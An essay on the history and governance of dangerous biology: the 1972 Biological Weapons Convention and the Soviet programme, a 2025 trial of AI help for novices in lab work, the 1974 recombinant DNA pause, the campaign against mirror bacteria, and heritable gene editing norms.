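In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), President Richard Nixon renounced every method of biological warfare. He limited American research to defence, such as immunisation, and asked the military how to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years, and that the weapons programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years of work.

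Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His government also had strategic reasons, which Jonathan Tucker described in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), a history of the decision. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, warned that by perfecting a cheap weapon of mass killing, the United States would help poorer countries threaten it. Nixon also wanted credit for restraint while people were protesting against American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

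Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States could safely hold back alone because it had nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did in its laboratories. Herbert York thought it could also have held back alone on the hydrogen bomb. Nixon said that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes.

The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, still allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. Scientists may need to know how a weapon would work in order to protect soldiers from it, but to outsiders this research can look the same as preparation for an attack.

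### The 1972 convention

Britain proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning both together, but it gave way in 1971. That December the UN General Assembly approved the Biological Weapons Convention by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, as the lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov records in his introduction to the treaty. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It now has 189 parties, and four more countries have signed but not ratified it, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

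Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They must also destroy any weapons they have or turn the materials to peaceful use, and must not help anyone else acquire them. The ban depends on the purpose of the work, so it does not need a list of forbidden organisms. It can cover a weapon that nobody had imagined in 1972, such as one made from mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules. But a ban based on purpose also makes violations harder to prove, because an inspector who finds a dangerous microbe still has to establish why it is there.

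The Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, as it had with nuclear weapons in 1946. An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons, but negotiators dropped the provision. The American government accepted a treaty without inspection partly because it had already given up its own biological weapons and thought such weapons had little military value. It therefore considered even a weak Soviet promise better than none.

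A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, and members must cooperate with any investigation the council starts, according to the treaty text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. But the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself, and Russia still can. No country used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

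The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, calls the treaty "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In the 1990s the treaty's members began work on a way to verify compliance. In 2001 the United States rejected the resulting draft protocol, arguing that its inspections would fail to catch violators and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research.

### The Soviet programme

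The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositary governments, with the United States and Britain. At about the same time, it began to expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, whose production of real vaccines and medicines gave it a civilian cover. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, with some estimates putting the number of employees at about 60,000.

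Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Andrei Sakharov thought Stalin would have reacted much the same way to American restraint on the hydrogen bomb. With no inspections on either side, the United States had no convincing way to show that its biological weapons programme was over. Proof might not have changed Soviet policy, since Soviet military leaders and scientists also had careers and budgets to protect.

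An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but outside scientists could not go there to check. Meselson, who investigated in the 1980s, thought the meat explanation plausible.

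In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that year. The team interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where each person had been in early April 1979. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Farther along that line, animals had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had breathed the disease in, whereas contaminated meat would usually have infected the gut.

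The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak. By contrast, American aircraft had detected the first Soviet atomic test within days. If a leak that killed dozens of people could stay in dispute for so long, other countries had little chance of detecting ordinary work inside a laboratory.

Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and foreign experts visited several sites in 1991. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992, and Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange visits. The arrangement broke down within a few years, before outsiders had seen Russia's main military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme,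 which Russia denies.

The Soviet violation is strong evidence against trusting a promise that nobody can check. Almost universal membership did not help, because other countries' signatures could not make up for cheating by the country with the largest programme.

### Why so few others have them

Even so, few countries are known to have built biological weapons since 1972. Iraq produced them in the 1980s, when it had signed the convention but not ratified it, and South Africa ran a smaller programme although it was a full member. The US government also accuses North Korea of having a biological weapons programme. No country claims to have biological weapons, whereas several have proudly announced nuclear tests.

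One explanation is that the weapons are much harder to make than they seem. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University studied American, Soviet and smaller programmes, partly through interviews with former weapons scientists. She argues that access to materials and published science matters less than people assume. Working with living organisms takes tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi found nuclear weapons design does, and no single person has all of it. Specialists have to learn to work together, and their organisation has to keep them together long enough to solve undocumented problems.

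Secrecy makes this harder. Managers who fear exposure separate teams, restrict what they may tell one another and choose people for loyalty. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, even the Soviet programme, with its huge budget, suffered from such divisions, and moving a production process between sites could take years although experienced staff went with it. Her findings suggest that a treaty can have an effect even without inspectors, because a ban forces governments to hide their programmes, which makes the work slower and more expensive. The effect is limited, since the Soviet Union hid its programme and still produced weapons.

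The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo met similar problems with far fewer resources. It had money, laboratories and several members with scientific training, and it tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to cause mass illness in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died in these biological attacks. Investigators found that one of the microbes it had spread was a harmless variety. The group's leader gave important work to trusted followers who lacked the right experience, and the need for secrecy kept them from seeking help. Aum's chemical attacks were deadlier. In March 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

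Aum is only one case, and a group with better scientists might have succeeded. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He killed himself before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, research that the convention permits gave the attacker the skills and materials that Aum lacked.

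### How much credit the treaty deserves

Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the treaty has had "a major part" in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The evidence is weaker than that phrase implies. The United States renounced its weapons before the treaty existed, and Britain had abandoned its offensive work in the 1950s. Most other countries had little use for a weapon that might infect their own population, and many gave up nothing they wanted by joining.

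The treaty probably made these decisions more durable. An American president who wanted to restart the programme would have had to break the treaty or leave it openly, which would have alarmed allies and given rivals an excuse to do the same. The treaty also requires members to pass laws against biological weapons at home. But it mostly strengthened a restraint that already existed, and was least effective against a determined government with the people and money to build weapons in secret.

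The difficulty of the work and the weapons' limited military value therefore deserve much of the credit. New technology could change both. If AI systems could replace much of the skill that Ouagrham-Gormley describes, more people would be able to make these weapons, and stopping them would depend more on the treaty and less on technical obstacles.

### Whether AI is lowering the barrier

Language models do well on written biology tests, but that doesn't prove that a beginner using one can do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025,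 both groups worked without instruction on a series of tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The virus was a kind that doctors use in gene therapy. The AI models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and almost every intermediate step was reached by more of its members, but in the full sample the difference was not statistically significant on any single task.

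Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

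The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. With the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, but the funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial.

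The participants' experience gives some support to Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. On the task where the team could test the effect of using AI more, heavier users did not succeed more often. However, more than half of the internet group managed another task that experts had expected to depend on personal teaching. Some tacit skills may be easier to learn alone than the experts thought, even without AI.

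The trial also removed obstacles that a secret weapons programme would face. The participants had a legal, fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or hide from the police. They practised separate steps and did not have to combine them into one project. The results therefore concern individual skill and do not show whether AI can help a group organise its work or keep it secret.

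The newest models in the trial dated from August 2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Developers describe more recent models as more capable in their system cards, the safety documents published with new models. In its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biological capability, the level it uses for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI has applied this level to its leading models since 2025 as a precaution, without claiming proof that novices would succeed.

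Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The warning does not contradict the trial's result, because it concerns people with far more resources than the students in the trial. A skilled team can spot a model's mistakes and may gain more from its correct answers.

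Developers rely largely on written tests and expert judgment for such assessments, but the trial showed that these can be poor predictors of what a beginner does in a laboratory. Outside checks are also new. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, described its review of the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. The available evidence suggests that AI has made planning and reading easier, but its effect on hands-on work is uncertain and may be growing.

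### The verification talks in 2026

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. AI might help compare countries' reports and find inconsistencies, but it cannot inspect a laboratory that a government keeps closed. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI also cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to.

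They have been discussing one again since 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At its August 2026 session, its Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, warned that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature and that governance risked falling behind. On the first day, delegates refused to confirm some passages they had already accepted in private. The United States, despite Trump's promise, questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. Iran and Russia had raised objections to the draft report in earlier sessions.

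By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because the rest included some of the most disputed passages and no part binds any country until all members accept the whole draft. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, said he was still optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

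The group's last planned session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and the next review conference follows in 2027. The draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. It would not create an inspectorate. It proposes another working group on verification, but delegates have not yet agreed whether that group may discuss legally binding measures.

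## Research pauses called by biologists, on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice asked one another to hold back from a line of research before it had harmed anyone. In 1974 they paused recombinant DNA experiments that several laboratories already knew how to do. In 2024 they warned against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. The Biological Weapons Convention would not have required either halt, because the researchers' purposes were peaceful.

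### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, to DNA that could carry it into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He hoped to learn how genes work in animal cells. Although *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, biologists used it because it grew easily and they understood it better than almost any other species, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

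When Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in New York, the virologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. He feared that altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and expose them to the virus's genes. Berg could not rule this out and put off that part of the experiment.

In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a much easier method. They inserted foreign DNA into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. They soon had *E. coli* copying genes for antibiotic resistance, and then a piece of frog DNA. Scientists who heard about this work at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

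His committee published its answer as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The eleven signatories of Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, included Boyer and Cohen. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where nature had not already done so
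- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria

Berg and colleagues asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. Much recombinant DNA research could continue, although people often describe the letter as a moratorium on it. Berg and colleagues also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to postpone or abandon worthwhile experiments.

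Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so it is safer to say that no violation is known.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. It drew 150 scientists according to the National Library of Medicine, or 134 according to Time's *Doomsday*. Some lawyers and journalists also came, and the lawyers warned the scientists that a laboratory might have to pay for injuries its organisms caused. This warning seems to have made strict rules more acceptable.

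The participants ended the pause for most experiments and agreed on containment that matched the estimated risk. Low-risk work required only good laboratory practice, while the riskiest permitted work required sealed rooms and filtered air. Scientists would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a careless escape would do less harm. A small class of experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, was to wait until better containment existed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes the meeting as extending the moratorium, which is accurate only for that small class.

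In June 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited some experiments. They did not bind private companies, although several companies said they would comply.

That same month Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on plans for recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a review board of local people then met twice a week through the autumn, and a complete ban was likely if the board could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city allowed the research but added a biohazards committee and regular inspections to the federal requirements. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so local regulation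 evidently did not drive the research away.

In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then ran the kind of experiment that had worried Pollack. In a high-containment laboratory, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice either were not infected or were infected far less easily than by the virus itself.

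NIH relaxed the guidelines several times starting in late 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. This resembled the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo later recommended, in which a regulator revises a cap as evidence arrives.

### Why a few laboratories were enough

In 1974 only a few laboratories had the skills and materials for recombinant DNA work. Most of the leaders of these laboratories knew one another, and the inventors of the easiest method had signed the letter. In 1939 Szilard needed only one other laboratory to keep a result secret, but the French physicists thought his proposal came from two outsiders. Berg had the backing of the national academy and of people any rival would have to respect.

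A biologist also had little to gain from breaking a pause in secret. Academic scientists earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation to colleagues and funders. A weapons programme, however, can benefit from results it keeps secret.

The pause also required little sacrifice. It lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and was due for review at a meeting that Berg's committee had requested in the same letter. A laboratory that waited could expect its rivals to wait too, and to learn before long how it might resume. Few companies had yet invested in the technique. Genentech, which Boyer helped found, began only in 1976.

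Breaking the rules became more tempting once the commercial value of the research was clear. By 1977 NIH required plasmids to be certified and, as a funder, could enforce that rule. That year researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing Harvard to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

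Critics objected that scientists had judged the risks of their own work. Almost everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist, and the public, which an accident might have harmed, had no say. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. According to an article in Issues in Science and Technology, the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of how society came to govern the technology. That is true of the permanent rules, but the scientists' pause gave others time to write them.

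The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They wanted an agreement on laboratory safety within four days, and a debate on either subject could have prevented one. But Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up Biopreparat, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons, and rules for university laboratories could not stop that work. The organisers left open the question of changing human heredity, which became urgent again when gene editing arrived.

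Other critics thought the pause unnecessary. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but later regretted it and dismissed the danger as imaginary. He was probably right that most of the experiments were safe, but nobody had the evidence in 1974, and starting to collect it justified a delay of only seven months.

### Organisms in mirror image

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. A molecule of the wrong handedness often does not fit the biological parts that would normally recognise it. Nearly all life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars, including those in DNA.

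Chemists can already make some mirror molecules. Mirror glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because the body's enzymes can't break it down. A mirror version of a drug may last longer in the body for the same reason. These molecules cannot reproduce, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says they are not a focus of concern.

The concern is a mirror bacterium, a living cell in which all these molecules are reversed. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might overlook a mirror bacterium or fail to destroy it. The viruses that kill bacteria and the microbes that eat them might also fail to recognise or destroy it. WHO warns that mirror bacteria could therefore cause fatal infections in many species and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most existing antibiotics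 would probably not work on them. Even if doctors found a treatment for people, nobody could give it to every wild animal and plant.

WHO also explains that existing life could not evolve into mirror life, because evolution works in small steps and the change would require reversing all of an organism's molecules at once. Terrorists or armies can collect anthrax from nature, but somebody would have to build the first mirror bacterium, so the danger would not arise if everyone who could build one held back.

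Nobody knows how such an organism would behave. Experts whom the British government consulted in January 2025 thought the reversal might protect a mirror bacterium but might also weaken it, making it less able to invade cells or use the nutrients in a body. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), they could not say which effect would matter more, and they thought many risks would remain unknown unless someone created mirror life.

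### The warning of December 2024

Scientists had warned of the danger in a letter to *Science* in 1992, but for decades nobody studied it thoroughly. Meanwhile, governments funded research toward mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design and build them. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

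Some scientists who had worked towards a mirror cell, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, later decided that the risk was too great. Adamala was the first author of a warning that 38 scientists from nine countries published in December 2024. They argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) and a 299-page technical report that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. They made no exception for bacteria with built-in safety features, because the features might fail or somebody might remove them.

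The biologists asked funders not to support research that aimed to create mirror bacteria. Their request left scientists free to make mirror molecules for medicine and to try to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, as slides from the National Academies confirm. They also wanted a wider discussion of how to handle useful technologies that could bring mirror life closer. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that they had called for a ban on research that could lead to such an organism, a broader restriction than they had requested. Much of the later argument has been about this difference.

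The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria expected that creating them would take 10 to 30 years. WHO puts it at least a decade away, and the British experts thought it was at least decades away, though they could not rule out a sudden breakthrough. On any of these estimates, the warning came much earlier in the technology's development than Berg's, which came about a year after a working method existed.

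### Scientists who disagree

Few scientists defend creating a mirror bacterium. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, said that pretty much everyone considers it a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists disagree about how likely the danger is and how much other research to restrict because of it.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China leads one of the main laboratories working on mirror molecules. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) accepted that researchers should not create organisms that could endanger health or the environment. But he opposed restrictions on basic research into mirror molecules, which he thinks could produce longer-lasting drugs, robust DNA data storage and enzymes that break down plastic. He argued that if scientists must stop work because of such a distant prospect,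 the same reasoning would justify precautionary rules across biology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

Zhu compared such a halt to banning molecular cloning, the recombinant DNA technique, long before anyone used it to make insulin. But biologists paused some cloning experiments in 1974, and bacteria were making human insulin four years later. The history therefore supports his case against a broad or permanent ban, but not against a narrow pause. His other comparison, with banning alternating current before cities had electricity, has a further weakness, because an electrical accident harms people nearby and engineers can switch the current off.

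As an alternative, Zhu proposed adaptive governance, with rules that change as knowledge grows. He suggested that governments could tighten the rules when somebody first builds an ordinary, non-mirror cell from separate parts. He expects a mirror cell to be much harder to build, so there would still be time to act. By then, scientists might also know how to detect and break down mirror organisms.

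Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this approach in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research institute RAND. They argue that there are few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's plan would work if the interval after his checkpoint were long and everyone noticed when it began. If the interval were short, governments would have to negotiate in a hurry, and more laboratories would be able to do the work than can today.

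Much of this dispute concerns the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It would help drug researchers produce mirror proteins, and Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016. Some scientists consider it a red line because it could also speed the creation of mirror life. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that he would prefer nobody to make one, but that he could accept its use outside cells if nobody then put it into an organism.

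Others doubt that the subject is urgent. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said in Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) that science is nowhere near a working mirror organism and that much of the discussion is speculative. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, thought the risks worth considering but warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. These points don't rebut the argument about irreversible harm, but they weaken the case for restricting useful work now, because the restrictions would hinder that work for years before they could prevent any harm.

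### Meetings, statements and no moratorium

In February 2025, fifty years after the first Asilomar meeting, biologists met there again to discuss the future of biotechnology. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester, and the US National Academies held a workshop. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings.

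UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible. It warned that continued progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, so more actors would be able to attempt it.

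These statements are not fully independent of one another. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the original warning, asked for the National Academies workshop. It also provides the secretariat for an international policy group described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Two of that group's four co-chairs are among the 38 authors. Two other authors took part in the British discussion, and another helped write the RAND report. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but a mistake in the original analysis could have passed from one body to the next. The German review is therefore more informative than another joint statement would be.

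Funding has also caused suspicion. Participants in a 2026 debate at WHO heard that public agencies had paid for the early research, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk had supported much of the later campaign against mirror life. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) presents this as a question about whose worldview sets the agenda. The question is fair, but who provided the money is not evidence of whether immune systems would recognise a mirror bacterium.

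Several American funders have said they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life. The main British public funder, UK Research and Innovation, has so far only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Ireland found in February 2026 that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium. The lack of one disappointed Fady, who thought a halt to work specifically aimed at mirror life should be uncontroversial. No moratorium or binding international rule appears to have followed since. A further conference took place in Singapore on 28 September, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") on the news site KZ24.

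It is not entirely clear whether anyone is still trying to create mirror bacteria. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, all research with that goal had stopped. A year later, Kalra and colleagues wrote that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell, but did not say whether those laboratories were still pursuing it. The two accounts are consistent if the laboratories have since given up that goal, but nobody is responsible for checking.

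Compliance with a ban would be difficult to check. The British experts noted that existing systems for detecting health threats recognise only molecules of natural handedness. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that researchers at Strathclyde and Durham universities have proposed a method that uses fluorescent probes and the way light twists as it leaves a sample. They have not yet tested it. Even if it works, it would find an organism only after someone had made it, so it would be more useful for responding to an escape than for enforcing a ban.

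### Who would have to hold back

Only a few well-funded laboratories could now make much progress towards a mirror bacterium. Scientists in China, the United States and Europe support restraint, and a few public funders could stop most of the work by withholding money. A pause therefore needs the agreement of only a small group, as it did in 1974. But this pause would have to last for decades, perhaps permanently. The necessary skills would spread in that time, and a promise among today's leading laboratories would not bind new ones.

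States have less reason to race to build mirror bacteria than they had to build the atomic bomb. A mirror bacterium that spread uncontrolled would harm the country that released it, so a government that believed the warning would gain nothing by building one first. Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so, and to work with China from the start. They also want research to be open, because secrecy would make each country suspect the other.

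A government or scientist who did not believe the warning might still go ahead. Kalra and colleagues list people who reject the evidence, think they could control the risks, or imagine they could use mirror bacteria as a controllable weapon. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since the person most likely to build the organism is the one who most underestimates the danger. A voluntary pause is least likely to stop such a person. Laws and limits on funding could help while the work remains expensive. *The Economist* has also proposed that countries monitor orders for unusual biochemical components and restrict AI systems that could help build the bacteria, according to KZ24.

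### Judging an early halt

A technology is easier to stop before it exists, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. In 2024 no company sold products that depended on mirror bacteria, and no patients were waiting for them. The researchers who changed course gave up a scientific ambition, but they could use most of their skills elsewhere. If biologists had tried to halt recombinant DNA work in 1984, they would have faced an industry and people with diabetes who used its insulin.

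Early restraint is also harder to evaluate. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments had visible effects because laboratories that could have done the experiments put them off. Scientists later did them under containment, then with fewer precautions, and no epidemic followed. Biologists can therefore say with some confidence that the moratorium controlled behaviour and that it probably prevented little or no harm.

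The absence of mirror bacteria today is almost no evidence about the warning's effect, because they may have been too difficult to make anyway. As an illustration, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the norm will stop everyone and that it will stop nobody. Suppose also that, without any restraint, there is a 5% chance that somebody would create a mirror bacterium within ten years. If none exists after ten years, the observer should raise the probability that the norm works from 50% to only about 51%. If the chance without restraint were 80% over thirty years, thirty years without a mirror bacterium would raise that probability from 50% to about 83%.

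The behaviour of scientists and funders is better evidence. Some researchers who wanted to create mirror life have publicly given up that goal, and some funders have refused to support it. The warning therefore changed people's plans, although nobody can know whether they would have succeeded. The norm has not yet been tested by a laboratory that is close to success and has a strong reason to continue, so there is little evidence of how durable it is.

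It may be easier to learn whether the danger is real. Scientists can test parts of the argument without bringing mirror life closer, though nobody can safely repeat what NIH did in the 1970s, when it made the feared organism in a sealed laboratory and tested it on mice. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The evidence on immune systems is less certain, partly because some of the sugars that immune systems use to recognise germs already vary in handedness between species. Fady wants laboratories to study this next, and the centre has drawn up a list of low-risk questions for them, with grants to pay for the work.

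## Heritable gene editing and the scientist who ignored the norm

No laboratory can yet break the norm against making mirror bacteria. In 2018 a Chinese scientist broke a similar norm, against making babies from gene-edited embryos. Most researchers in the field supported that norm, and dozens of governments had written it into policy.

### Editing patients and editing embryos

Most gene editing in medicine is somatic, meaning it changes cells whose DNA does not pass to children. For example, doctors can edit the blood-forming cells of a person with sickle cell disease. American regulators approved that treatment, the first to use CRISPR, in December 2023 (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). If something goes wrong, it harms only the patient, who agreed to the risk.

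In heritable editing, scientists change an egg, sperm or embryo and then use it to start a pregnancy. The child's children may inherit the change, and none of them can consent to it. Scientists can also edit embryos in a laboratory without implanting them. Huang Junjiu's team in China first did this in 2015, and many Western scientists objected even though the embryos could not have developed into babies.

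### The conditions of 2015

In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research on embryos but said that nobody should use edited embryos to start a pregnancy. It said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Any clinical use would also need regulatory oversight.

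The twelve members of the organising committee signed the statement, including Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. The committee members spoke only for themselves, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* points out that the summit was not designed to produce consensus among participants. The statement did not specify who would decide that society had reached a consensus, or what would happen to a scientist who did not wait for one. A European treaty, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, forbids heritable changes, but China never joined it.

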